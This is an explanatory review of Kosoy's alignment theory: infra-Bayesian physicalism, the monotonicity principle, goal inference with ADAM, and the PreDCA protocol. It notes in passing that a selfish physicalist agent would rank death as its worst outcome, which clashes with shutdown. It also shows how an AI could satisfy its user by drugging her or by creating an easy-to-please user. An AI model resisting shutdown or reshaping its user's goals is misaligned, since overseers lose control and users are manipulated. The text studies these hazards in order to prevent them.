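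AIXI therefore penalises a correct theory of the world for the length of its bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel (2021) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that this leads to strange beliefs. Suppose an AI has learned ordinary physics, and someone is about to throw a towel over its camera. One of the AI's hypotheses is that physics stays normal until every pixel goes black, and then the strength of electromagnetism changes. "Every pixel is black" is easy to express in terms of the AI's inputs, so the exception might add only 20 bits to the program. Like the trick box that changed after a thousand presses, the hypothesis then keeps about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics until the towel lands. A law of physics with the same exception would have to single out one camera from all the other matter in the universe, so a physicist would give it practically no weight.

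Such an agent also can't reason about its origins. People believe in evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it doesn't count explaining that existence as evidence for a theory. The penalty for bridge rules can also make AIXI too ready to believe that it is in a simulation, which matters for PreDCA.

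A Solomonoff predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes before it catches up with one that had the right bridge rule from the start, so a defender of AIXI could reply that the agent only has to learn the rule once. Kosoy and Appel answer that each extra bit may slow practical algorithms far more, as in the password game, where one more bit doubles the learning time. The towel is also a problem for an agent that has already learned its bridge rule, because the agent has no data yet on what happens when the pixels go black.

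### Beliefs about physics and computation

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), which Kosoy has since renamed Formal Computational Realism, describes the world without referring to the agent's inputs. One of the two parts of an IBP hypothesis is a set Φ of possible physical states, where a state can be a whole history of the universe. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one can describe atoms and another quantum fields.

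The other ingredient is a set Γ of computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Only one of these universes is right, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. For example, some contain a wrong value for the 700th digit of π. Some programs never halt and so have no output, but Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because the agent will never see evidence about the output it imagines for them.

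A hypothesis is a joint belief Θ about Γ and Φ. It has to be joint because the two are connected. If a computer is about to print the 700th digit of π, what appears on the screen depends on what the digit is. Like other infra-Bayesian beliefs, Θ is a set of distributions and can include Knightian uncertainty. (Their probabilities may add up to less than 1.)

The bridge transform uses these connections to determine which programs the universe runs. To each pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x, it adds a set α containing every computational universe that the physical facts leave open. The universe runs a program exactly when all members of α agree on the program's output.

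Formally, the bridge transform Br(Θ) contains every distribution over triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions:

1. y is always a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, if one replaces each y with s(y), deletes the triples where s(y) is not in α, and then ignores α, the result is still in Θ.

The second condition is a counterfactual test. If α leaves two outputs open, swapping one for the other must produce a situation the hypothesis also allows.

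### A universe with one stored bit

Let P be a program that outputs 1 if the 700th digit of π is even and 0 if it is odd. Suppose the universe consists of a single stored bit, and that both the bit and P's output are 1. Does the universe run P, or does the bit merely match P's output?

Whether the universe runs P depends on the hypothesis. In the Copier universe, the stored bit always equals P's output. If P did not run, the physical facts would leave both outputs open, as in the triple (1, {0,1}, 1), where P's output and the stored bit are both 1. This triple fails the test because changing P's output to 0 gives an output of 0 with a stored bit of 1, which is impossible in Copier. With α = {1}, the triple passes because condition 2 deletes the triple that the same change produces. The Copier universe therefore runs P.

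In the Fixed universe, the bit is 1 whatever P outputs. Changing the output to 0 now gives a situation the hypothesis allows, so the triple passes and P need not be running.

There are also cases in between. If a noisy copier stores the right output 90% of the time, the bit's distribution still depends on P, but the distributions for the two outputs overlap. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability of P not running equals the size of this overlap:

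highest probability that P doesn't run = 1 − d(φ₀, φ₁)

Here φ₀ and φ₁ are the distributions of the bit when P outputs 0 and 1 respectively, and d is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

| Universe | Chance the bit is 1 if P outputs 0 | Chance the bit is 1 if P outputs 1 | Highest probability that P doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
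| Copier | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Noisy copier | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Fixed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The noisy copier behaves as if it copied P's output 80% of the time and flipped a coin the other 20%. In the Scrambled universe, a coin flip decides whether the bit is P's output or its opposite, so the bit alone gives no information about P's output. If the physical state also recorded how the coin landed, the bit and that record together would determine P's output, and the universe would be running P.

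Here, a universe "runs" a program if it contains information about the program's output, even if no machine works through the steps. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 63 items arranged in a 7 by 9 grid, which counts as running the program "what is 7 × 9?".

The test only works if the agent is unsure what P outputs. If the hypothesis already includes the fact that P outputs 1, changing the output to 0 always gives a contradiction, and even Fixed counts as running P. Giving each output an ordinary 50% probability also fails, because changing every output to 0 would give 0 a probability of 100%, which contradicts the hypothesis. The agent needs Knightian uncertainty about the output, so this version of physicalism has to be infra-Bayesian.

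In this theory, what the universe runs depends on what the agent knows, and this may seem odd. Kosoy and Appel raise the problem and tentatively answer that the agent is part of the universe, so if it has learned a fact, the universe does contain that information. They would like to prove that different physicalist agents come to agree on which programs run, but they have not done so.

### How the agent finds itself

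The agent is also a program, G, which takes a history h of actions and observations as input and outputs the next action, G(h). Programs can obtain their own source code by a standard trick called quining, so the agent can apply the same test to itself. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares the case where G lifts its left hand on seeing red with the case where G lifts its right. If the physical universe would differ between the two cases, the universe runs G with a red room as input, and the agent exists there and sees red. Because this test determines what the agent sees, the hypothesis needs no rule for where the camera is.

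This also replaces ordinary updating. The agent chooses a whole policy in advance. Its choice of what to do on seeing red makes no difference under a hypothesis where the universe never runs G on that input, so the agent can ignore that hypothesis when making that choice. It then acts as if seeing red had ruled the hypothesis out. Similarly, a theory under which the agent probably exists influences its choices more than one under which it almost certainly doesn't, so evolution can have more influence because it explains how the agent came to be.

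The number of identical copies makes no difference to a physicalist agent. Kosoy asked Filan to imagine two servers running the same AI in different rooms, then the same servers in one room, then a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. It is hard to say at what point the two copies become one, and a physicalist agent doesn't have to decide. Copies that see different things do count separately.

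If R is the combined result of applying the bridge transform to each hypothesis in the prior, the loss of a policy π is

Loss(π) = max over the distributions in R consistent with π of the expected value of L(y, α)

where L is a loss function, a score that the agent tries to keep low. This is maximin again, with losses in place of rewards.

For G to be consistent with π, Kosoy and Appel require it to follow π only on histories where the universe has also run G on every earlier stage and the agent's computer has given correct answers. Without this restriction, the agent would have to take responsibility for what it does in simulations where someone runs G with false memories, so it could never trust its own memory enough to learn. Sleep doesn't violate the requirement about earlier stages, because the inputs only have to continue from where they left off.

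They also proved that, where there is a clean boundary between agent and environment and the laws are ordinary, the old and new methods give a selfish agent the same expected loss under each policy. This holds even if the agent has a computer, as long as the programs it runs are independent of the agent. The two methods can differ in problems like Newcomb's, where a predictor might simulate the agent, because a selfish physicalist agent also cares about what happens to it in the simulation.

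AIXI would not discover physicalism by itself, even though it considers every computable hypothesis. A physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's own source code, and AIXI has no source code because it is uncomputable. Kosoy told Filan that agents with access to a computer might get round this, but that she and Appel were still a little confused about it.

### Values about computations

The loss L(y, α) depends on which programs run and what they output. It can't depend directly on the physical state, because each hypothesis describes that state in its own terms. An agent that cared about paperclips would need a translation from quantum fields into paperclips, and that would be another bridge rule.

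A selfish agent can instead care about which inputs the universe feeds to G. It might want the universe to run G on the experience of taking a bath. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines "diamond". It then wants the universe to run the computations that simulate this theory with a lot of diamond in it. Kosoy and Appel expect human values to work in much the same way, with a theory of people in place of the theory of diamonds. They leave open how to handle theories that involve chance.

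This removes one obstacle to defining alignment. A person can care about malaria patients they will never meet, because those patients' minds are among the computations the universe runs. An AI and its user can have the same loss function even if they have different sensors and limbs, since both functions concern the same set of programs.

An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent can't value a thing more than a perfect simulation of it. If the universe obeys classical physics and contains a computer that simulates a quantum world, the agent values the simulated world as much as a real one. Some people will find this liberating, as Kosoy says, and others will see it as a reason to reject the approach.

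### The monotonicity principle

A more awkward restriction is that, under the bridge transform, a physicalist agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. In the Fixed universe, for example, P may or may not be running. The triple (1, {1}, 1), which means that P runs, passes the test as well, because any change to the output produces a triple that condition 2 deletes. The same argument works for every hypothesis.

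Kosoy and Appel's reason is that any description of the world may leave out detail. The Fixed universe, for example, might contain a second, much smaller bit that copies P's output, and an agent that discovered this bit would learn that P had been running all along. If the coarser description had ruled this out, learning more about the world would contradict the agent's earlier beliefs instead of narrowing them down.

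Combined with worst-case reasoning, this limits what the agent can want. Suppose a certain program simulates a person in agony, and the agent can either start it or leave it alone. The table shows the worst-case loss for an agent that wants the program to run and for one that wants it not to, if each assigns a loss of 10 to the outcome it dislikes:

| Action | Does the program run? | Agent that wants it to run | Agent that wants it not to run |
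|---|---|---|---|
| Start it | Certainly | 0 | 10 |
| Leave it alone | Possibly | 10 | 10 |

The second agent has no reason to leave the program alone. Its worst case is always that the program is already running somewhere, so its wish has no effect on what it does. In general, an agent with any loss function L behaves as if it had the function

L′(y, α) = max of L(y, β) over all sets β that contain y and lie within α

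Smaller sets mean that more programs are running, so running more programs can never be worse under L′. This is the monotonicity principle. For instance, if an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, then seeing neither must be its worst outcome and seeing both must be its best.

For a selfish agent, death must then be the worst outcome, which is a drawback in an AI that people may want to shut down. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and adding a separate world full of misery never makes things worse. Most people disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

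Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible response was that humans aren't perfect physicalists, because evolution never required them to be. They also suggested that people who seem to prefer death to suffering may expect something other than complete nonexistence. Finally, they considered accepting the principle as a correct account of value.

They argued that an AI with monotonic values might still serve its user well in practice. It would choose wrongly between destroying everything and something even worse, but a great deal must already have gone wrong for it to face that choice. It might also fail when serving several people, by creating a separate world for each even if Alice's world contained atrocities against Bob. This argument is informal, and they acknowledged that they might have overlooked other failures. Reviewing the post later, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences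 the strongest objection to the theory.

### Removing the principle

Kosoy has since proposed a version of IBP without the monotonicity principle. Ogren gives the definitions and proves the basic properties in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The new version keeps the rule that a hypothesis can't confidently predict a program's output unless the universe runs that program, but drops the assumption that any other program might be running too.

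The main change is a "conservative" bridge transform. It starts with the possibilities that the original transform allows and keeps those in which as little as possible is running. It then adds whatever else the rule about outputs requires, so a program runs only if something in the hypothesis requires it to. Copier still runs P under this version, but Fixed definitely doesn't. In the example of the person in agony, leaving the program alone now has a loss of 0, so the second agent leaves it alone.

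Such an agent can also avoid causing suffering while it thinks. To predict how a person would respond to torture, it can use rough rules to narrow down the answer without running the full simulation.

Ogren proves that, for finite sets of programs and physical states, the conservative transform always produces a valid hypothesis and applying it a second time changes nothing. But it lacks the property that motivated the original transform. If the Fixed universe turns out to contain a second bit that copies P's output, an agent that was sure P wasn't running was wrong. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning.

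Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle is partly right about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits the guarantees anyone can prove. The new version lets an AI want a suffering computation not to run, but it is much harder to guarantee that the AI will find out whether it has prevented one.

### Can a physicalist agent learn?

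The 2021 post proves no regret bounds. Kosoy told Filan that it should be possible to prove some very simple ones. For example, if the agent could find out which universe it was in through an experiment that added little to its loss, its total loss should be nearly as low as if it had known from the start. Such a result would also support the rule about false memories, which Kosoy and Appel called tentative because they had little else to justify it.

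She later wrote a more detailed definition of learning for physicalist agents. The agent has three parts. A Learner designs a program, a Simulator runs computational experiments for it, and a Controller then runs the finished program in the outside world. During training, the Learner sees only the results of the experiments, from which it learns about mathematics, including how well its possible plans would work given its prior about physics.

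Kosoy chose mathematics because the physical world contains traps, but an agent with enough computing power can safely test almost any calculation. By learning enough mathematics, the agent can approximate the best plan for its prior. The definition requires regret to vanish as the time available for computation grows.

To make unlimited experiments possible, she ignores their side effects, including any suffering inside the simulations. This is awkward for a theory in which all value lies in computations. She also says the hidden side effects of computation might be dangerous, but thinks the danger is small because the agent can't observe the outside world during training. The proposal specifies what a learning algorithm should achieve but doesn't provide one.

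Progress on these questions has been slow. A year after the original post, Kosoy wrote that she had spent most of her time on infra-Bayesian bandits and hadn't got far with the open problems in physicalism. Her funding appeal for CORAL doesn't list physicalism among the group's main areas, although she names Physicalist Superimitation, which depends on physicalism, as a candidate alignment protocol.

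### A test on quantum mechanics

In the toy examples, it is fairly obvious which programs should count as running. Quantum mechanics is a harder test, because physicists agree on how to use the theory but have argued for about a century over what it implies about the world. Its Born rule gives the probability of each result of any single measurement. But the theory assigns no joint probabilities to the results of incompatible measurements, such as those of position and momentum.

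Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the state of a system collapses to match each result an observer sees, while under the many-worlds interpretation it never collapses and every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. Kosoy finds the Copenhagen interpretation inadequate for an agent that cares about things it doesn't observe, and argues that many-worlds gives no principled way to calculate how likely the agent is to see each result.

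*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Gergely Szűcs, 2024) applied the original bridge transform to a simple agent that makes quantum measurements and records the results in its memory. The agent and its surroundings form one quantum system whose state never collapses. The hypothesis is that every possible measurement of this system has a result, with probabilities given by the Born rule, and that there is complete Knightian uncertainty about how the results of different measurements are correlated.

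The bridge transform then determines which histories the universe runs the agent on. By the monotonicity principle, any history might be among them, so Szűcs asks how likely it can be that no copy of the agent sees a given event. If the event has probability p under the Copenhagen interpretation, the highest such probability lies between

1 − √(2p − p²) and 1 − p

| Copenhagen probability of the event | Lower limit | Upper limit |
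|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98.6% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 13.4% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.005% | 1% |

The upper limit is the Copenhagen answer. The two limits converge for events that are nearly impossible or nearly certain, which is enough to recover ordinary statistics. If an agent measures thousands of identical particles, the event "the results differ greatly from the Born rule" has a tiny p, so there is almost certainly no copy that sees it.

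The interpretations differ for a single measurement with two equally likely results. The probability that no copy sees a particular result is at most 13.4%, so different copies see both results at least 73% of the time. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that, outside strange experiments, there would be just one branch and one copy of everything, but Szűcs calls the outcome a form of many-worlds. He notes that the two interpretations may agree exactly in the limit where the agent has very many possible actions.

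The extra copies can affect decisions. Suppose one result of that measurement leads to a loss of 1 point on every later step and the other leads to no loss. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the expected loss is 0.5 points per step. A selfish physicalist agent expects about 0.13, because the loss function that Kosoy and Appel propose counts only the best-off copy. Szűcs proves that the lowest achievable losses per step under the two approaches agree in the long run if the agent can always get from any state to any other. Like the regret bounds for ordinary learning, this theorem doesn't cover environments with traps.

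He also considers Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend believes her measurement caused a collapse, she and Wigner can make different predictions about what Wigner will see. She may then choose a worse action than she would if she calculated without collapse, whereas a physicalist friend chooses the better one.

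Kosoy called the work a milestone, since she hadn't been sure that it would succeed at all. It tests whether the bridge transform gives sensible answers about which observers exist when the physics is realistic and confusing. It assumes the Born rule and makes no new predictions for physicists to test. The answers are mostly sensible, but Szűcs's model still divides the universe into an agent and its surroundings, and its only programs are the agent's own responses, so it doesn't test whether an agent could find itself in a universe described without that division. Kosoy also notes that someone needs to recheck the results for the version of IBP without the monotonicity principle.

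## How could an AI work out what another agent wants?

An AI could in principle use the bridge transform to determine which programs the universe runs. If one of those programs is a person, the AI would still have to work out what the person wants. Researchers studying this problem usually infer goals from behaviour, assuming that people do what is best for their goals, perhaps with some random error.

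But every behaviour is optimal for some goal. A robot that delivers parcels around a town might want to deliver parcels, but its behaviour is also optimal for the goal "do exactly what this robot does". Likewise, a rock is perfectly rational if its goal is to lie where it is.

### Why Occam's razor is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a theorem about this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The person's policy is p(R). They assume that the AI already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy.

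So the robot might want anything, and the AI can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

The usual way around such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. Three silly explanations come close to this minimum:

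- The robot has no preferences, and its planner always outputs this policy.
- The robot wants to act exactly as it does, and always picks the most rewarding action.
- The robot hates acting exactly as it does, and always picks the least rewarding action.

A sensible explanation also has to separate the robot's aims from its mistakes, which takes extra bits. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very few bits, so "it wants to deliver parcels and is fairly good at it" is about as simple as "it wants to prevent deliveries and is fairly bad at it". This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

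They conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that it cannot infer from observation. People presumably share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

### Kosoy's answer

Kosoy thinks that behaviour can reveal goals after all. She scores each possible goal by how hard it is to do as well at it as the agent does, then subtracts the complexity of the goal. The version she used for PreDCA in 2022 is

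score(U) = −log₂ Pr[V(π′, U) ≥ V(π, U)] − K(U)

Here π is the agent's policy, V(π, U) is the expected utility it achieves for the goal U, and π′ is a policy drawn at random. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, the first term is 10 bits. K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the goal. The probability that the agent has goal U is proportional to 2 to the power of this score, so each extra bit makes a goal twice as likely.

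In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposed a related measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM):

g(π) = sup over U, M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π at the goal U. M is a universal programming language. It determines a Solomonoff prior, which the formula uses to calculate expected utility. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both U and M. In effect, M describes what the agent believes and U describes what it wants.

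ADAM looks for the simplest policy that does as well as the agent, whereas the PreDCA formula adds up the probabilities of all such policies. Suppose random policies come from a Solomonoff prior, which gives a 600-bit policy a probability of about 2^(−600). If 1,024 policies of that length do as well as the agent and no others matter, the PreDCA formula's first term is 590 bits and ADAM's is 600. ADAM also chooses both the agent's goal and its beliefs, while the PreDCA formula chooses only the goal.

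### The robot's goal in bits

Suppose the shortest program for the robot's policy is 1,000 bits long, and no policy shorter than 600 bits delivers parcels as well. (These numbers are invented.) With the robot's beliefs held fixed, ADAM gives these scores:

| Goal | Complexity of the goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | 50 bits | 600 bits | 550 |
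| Do exactly what this robot does | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| None, every outcome is equally good | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| Prevent deliveries | 52 bits | 10 bits | −42 |

The contrived goal fails because its description has to contain the whole policy, and that length cancels out everything the robot gains by being hard to match. Having no goal is simple, but then any policy does equally well. If the robot wanted to prevent deliveries, standing still would be a better policy, and it takes only 10 bits to describe.

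Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, but Kosoy gets around it by assuming that an agent is better at achieving its own goal than simpler policies are. This assumption rules out the robot that wants to prevent deliveries and is bad at it, though no observation could prove that such a robot doesn't exist. Her score therefore looks like a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. But it's much more general than a list of human biases, and if it were enough, an AI could infer goals without a detailed theory of human psychology.

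### What is known about ADAM

Kosoy lists four properties of ADAM that she considers easy to check. AIXI has an infinite score. "Do whatever is best for this goal" is a short description of AIXI, but it isn't a program anyone can run, and no runnable policy does as well.

A computable policy can't score much more than its own complexity, so one can read the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. For the robot, that would be 550 out of 1,000. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, and in some of them nearly every bit contributes.

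Finally, the score changes by at most a constant when complexity is measured with a different universal machine. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure lacks this property. For some universal machines, even AIXI keeps repeating one action, because under its prior every other action leads to an inescapable hell. An agent can have such beliefs under ADAM, but the bits needed to describe them lower its score.

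Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she knew little else about ADAM. She didn't know whether it always agrees, up to a constant, with the PreDCA way of counting policies, but she slightly preferred ADAM because she could prove more about it. Random bits easily make a policy complex, but she conjectured that they rarely produce agency. More precisely, if a short program uses coin flips to generate a policy, the policy's average score should be no more than about the length of the program.

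Another open problem is whether the policies that a machine with n internal states can carry out all score far below their upper bound of about n log n. One reader suggested that all the scores would be tiny, because a short program could try every machine up to a certain size and imitate the best. Kosoy replied, in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, that no program can make this comparison, because it depends on the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable.

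### Would a copy of a brain be the best explanation?

A reader of an early summary of PreDCA raised a more worrying possibility. If someone has made more choices than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the best explanation of those choices might be that their goal is to act exactly as that brain does.

This would happen if the formula drew random policies uniformly from all sequences of actions. Suppose the robot has made 5,000 choices between left and right. A random sequence matches all of them with probability 2^(−5000), so the goal of copying the robot scores 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 bits. If one sequence in 2^3000 delivers parcels as well as the robot, the goal of delivering parcels scores only 3,000 − 50 = 2,950 bits. More data would make this worse, because the copying goal gains a full bit with every choice.

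The 2023 definition avoids the problem by drawing policies from a Solomonoff prior. The 1,000-bit program that runs the robot then has a probability of about 2^(−1000), however many choices the robot makes. The first term for the copying goal therefore can't exceed about 1,000 bits, and subtracting the goal's own complexity, also about 1,000 bits, keeps its score near zero. ADAM avoids the problem too, because its first term can't exceed the complexity of the robot's policy.

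But a goal could still include part of a policy. Suppose the robot always takes a slow road by the river, and because of this detour, a policy of only 600 bits can deliver parcels as well as the robot does. The goal "deliver parcels by the river road" might take 70 bits to describe. If a policy needs 900 bits to match the robot at this goal, the score is 830, which is higher than the 550 for simply delivering parcels. ADAM would then treat the detour as something the robot wants.

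Another explanation is that the robot only wants to deliver parcels but believes the river road is the fastest. If the false belief also adds 20 bits, this explanation has the same score of 830. An AI trying to help the robot would need to know which explanation is right, because it should keep to the river road if the robot prefers that route but point out a faster one if the robot is mistaken.

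The robot's policy may contain enough information to decide, because it covers every possible history, including those in which the robot learns how fast the other roads are. If the robot would then switch roads, the false belief is the better explanation, but if it would never switch, the tie remains. Kosoy's view that people drop irrational habits once they learn about them suggests that many human cases resemble the robot that switches. She also wants "policy" to cover more than visible behaviour, and speculates that it could include some of a person's inner mental life. Still, she suspects that the goal is somewhat ambiguous whenever an agent's score is finite, and that a designer could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by being cautious.

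### Optimisers that score too low

ADAM can also give low scores to systems that are obviously good at pursuing a goal, such as a sophisticated program for factoring large numbers. A program that tries every possible divisor might be only a few hundred bits long, and it always succeeds if it has unlimited time. Because ADAM doesn't count time, no factoring program can score more than those few hundred bits for this goal.

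A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes this objection more general. One can write a fairly short program that approximates AIXI for a given goal U, with a number n that controls how good the approximation is. Its complexity is about

C + K(U) + K(n)

where C is the length of the general algorithm. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so n can be astronomically large while K(n) is only a few bits. The program then pursues U extremely well, but subtracting K(U) leaves a score of only about C + K(n). The commenter argued, without a full proof, that no other choice of goal would raise the score much.

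Kosoy agreed that this was important and said it was why she expected this form of ADAM to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to account for computing time. In 2020 she had sketched a measure that increases with a policy's length, the time and memory it uses, and the time and memory needed to produce it. The measure uses the logarithm of each time, so searching through all n-bit strings adds about as much as storing n bits. Trying every divisor of a 1,000-bit number can take about 2^500 steps, which would add roughly 500 bits to the total. She would eventually like to base the measure on a prior that a real computer can use, but nobody has found a suitable one.

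### Can one policy have two goals?

Even with a perfect agent, an AI can infer the goal only if different goals lead to different behaviour. In 2023 Kosoy proposed a conjecture about this for the simplest case, in which the AI already knows the agent's prior and the agent is the AIXI for some computable utility function. The conjecture was that if the same policy is the AIXI for both U₁ and U₂, these must be "locally equivalent". This means that for every infinite history x, all histories that share a long enough beginning with x satisfy

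U₁ = α · U₂ + β

for some α > 0 and some β. The two constants may be different for different histories x.

In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, a reader asked whether squaring a utility function would leave the best policy unchanged. Kosoy answered that it wouldn't, because squaring changes expected values. A guaranteed utility of 0.5 is as good as a 50% chance of 1, but after squaring, the guaranteed option has an expected utility of 0.25 and the gamble 0.5.

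Frank_R also asked about changes to the utility function that matter only in situations the agent never reaches. In Go, for example, making one bizarre losing position slightly worse shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" for this reason. If the robot never drives into the river, assigning zero utility to every history where it does leaves its policy optimal, but the new utility function need not be locally equivalent to the old one.

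This matters because an AI that uses the inferred goal to do better than the person might take actions the person never would. Kosoy suggested several repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations, not on actions.
- Restrict the kind of reward function the agent can have.
- Compare the two goals only on histories that the policy can reach, though this may be too weak for her alignment protocol.
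- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take, though it isn't clear how to extend this to agents with finite scores.

Another comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a counterexample to the first repair. Suppose an agent has two buttons and a lamp, and utility depends only on k, the number of times the lamp lights before it first stays dark. Utility is 1 − 2^(−k) under one goal and 1 − 3^(−k) under the other. If the agent's prior favours worlds in which the left button lights the lamp, always pressing left is optimal for both goals. But the ratio of the two utilities' shortfalls from 1 is (3/2)^k, which grows without limit, so no single α works for histories in which the lamp stays lit for a very long time. The policy of always pressing left is so simple that its score is tiny, and the commenter couldn't find a similar example with an infinite score.

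The AI may not need to identify the goal exactly, as long as acting on its best guess serves the true goal nearly as well. In 2020, Kosoy conjectured that this holds for agents with high enough scores, but she soon came to think her formal statement of this conjecture was false too.

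## How would PreDCA make an AI serve its user?

In 2022 Kosoy proposed an alignment protocol called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). An AI that followed it would work out which person started it, infer that person's goals and pursue them. The protocol combines the bridge transform, which finds the programs a universe runs, with the agency score, which identifies which of those programs are agents and what their goals are.

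Suppose Ruth, a doctor who wants as few people as possible to suffer from malaria, is alone in a room with a computer that has a terminal and a camera pointed at her. She presses a key to start the AI. Nobody has told the AI who Ruth is or what she wants, and she has no button for rewarding it. Its designers have given it only a mathematical definition of "the goals of the user", and it has to learn enough about the world to find out what those goals are.

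### Detecting precursors

A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. More exactly, an agent H is a precursor of the AI under a hypothesis Θ if there is some policy such that, had H followed it, the universe would not run the AI's program. Ruth is a precursor because she could have left the key alone. So are the engineers who made the computer's chips, a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and perhaps some distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago.

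Agents that the AI creates later are not precursors. The test doesn't assume a particular policy for the AI, so a program that runs only if the AI acts in a certain way doesn't count as running. Without this rule, the AI could build an agent that is very easy to please and make that agent its user.

The definition fails when Ruth is certain to press the key under a hypothesis. Supposing that she doesn't press it then contradicts the hypothesis, so there is no world in which to check whether the AI exists. The test therefore doesn't count Ruth as a precursor, although she is the most obvious one. Kosoy's counterfactuals only make sense for choices that the hypothesis leaves open. An agent can safely assume that its hypotheses leave its own future actions open, but not that they leave open what somebody else did in the past.

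Kosoy suggests fixing this by considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that don't take much longer to describe. One of them might have the same physics but leave open whether Ruth presses the key. In that version, the AI wouldn't exist if Ruth didn't press it, so Ruth counts as a precursor. Nobody has proved that this always finds the right agents, and in 2022 Kosoy listed possible "major conceptual holes" in the definition among her main concerns.

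### Classifying them

The AI then classifies human precursors as benign, animals and earlier AIs as irrelevant, and anything that is clearly none of these as malign. It discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor, because under such a hypothesis someone hostile is probably running the AI in a simulation.

The AI could tell the classes apart using each agent's agency score and apparent computing power, along with a rough model of humans from neuroscience. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building this classifier, which needs knowledge from outside computer science.

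This still leaves every human who could have prevented the AI, including the chip engineers. To pick out Ruth, Kosoy soon added that the user is, roughly, the precursor with the shortest loop of influence from the AI and back. Suppose the AI prints one of 1,024 symbols at random. Ruth sees it, so her observations contain all 10 bits of information about the AI's choice. If she types an answer, her choice affects the AI within a few seconds. A colleague who hears about the symbol over lunch might take an hour to complete the loop, and an alien 50 light years away would need at least a century.

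The link from Ruth to the AI is harder to measure than the link from the AI to Ruth, because a camera can't record every nerve signal that leaves her brain. Kosoy therefore suggested setting a time limit so short that only the user could complete the loop, then choosing the agent with the strongest link within that time.

### Assisting the user

In the original version, the AI would combine the utility functions of all its human precursors. It would also have to combine the results from different hypotheses, either by putting them on a common scale or by choosing its policy through a vote in which more probable hypotheses count for more. If Ruth is the only user, the AI infers her utility function from her policy and looks for the best way to satisfy it.

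The AI serves only the goal Ruth had before it could influence her. If it served whatever she wanted at each moment, it could succeed by changing what she wanted. Suppose its best plan against malaria would achieve 70% of what she hopes for, but a drug could make her content to stare at a wall. An AI that scored itself by her new goal would get 100% for drugging her. But drugging her achieves nothing toward the goal she had when she pressed the key, because it cures nobody of malaria.

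In this theory, agents are programs, and a program determines a response to every possible input. So if the AI can identify Ruth's program from her past, it can also infer what she would have done in situations she never met, including most of the choices that a powerful AI would face. Kosoy notes that the AI will still need a way to choose between equivalent programs, and suggests using their complexity.

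The AI has to reconstruct Ruth's past from what it can observe now, such as records, other people's memories and the contents of her house. One reader asked what would happen if someone destroyed or faked this evidence. Another replied that events leave so many physical traces that a capable AI would notice the tampering, and that an AI with a badly wrong picture of the world would be too weak to be dangerous. This is only partly convincing, because burning Ruth's diary could leave the AI wrong about her without making it any worse at chemistry or computer security.

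Fixing the user's goals at one moment also raises a moral problem, since Ruth may later reject some of the views she holds now. If she already wants to be able to change her mind, this wish is part of her utility function and the AI should respect it. Otherwise the AI would keep acting on views she no longer held.

### The 2023 version

Kosoy revised the protocol in 2023 and renamed it Physicalist Superimitation (PSI). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines superimitation as receiving another agent's policy and pursuing that agent's goals significantly better than the agent does. An AI that only imitated Ruth would fight malaria about as well as she does.

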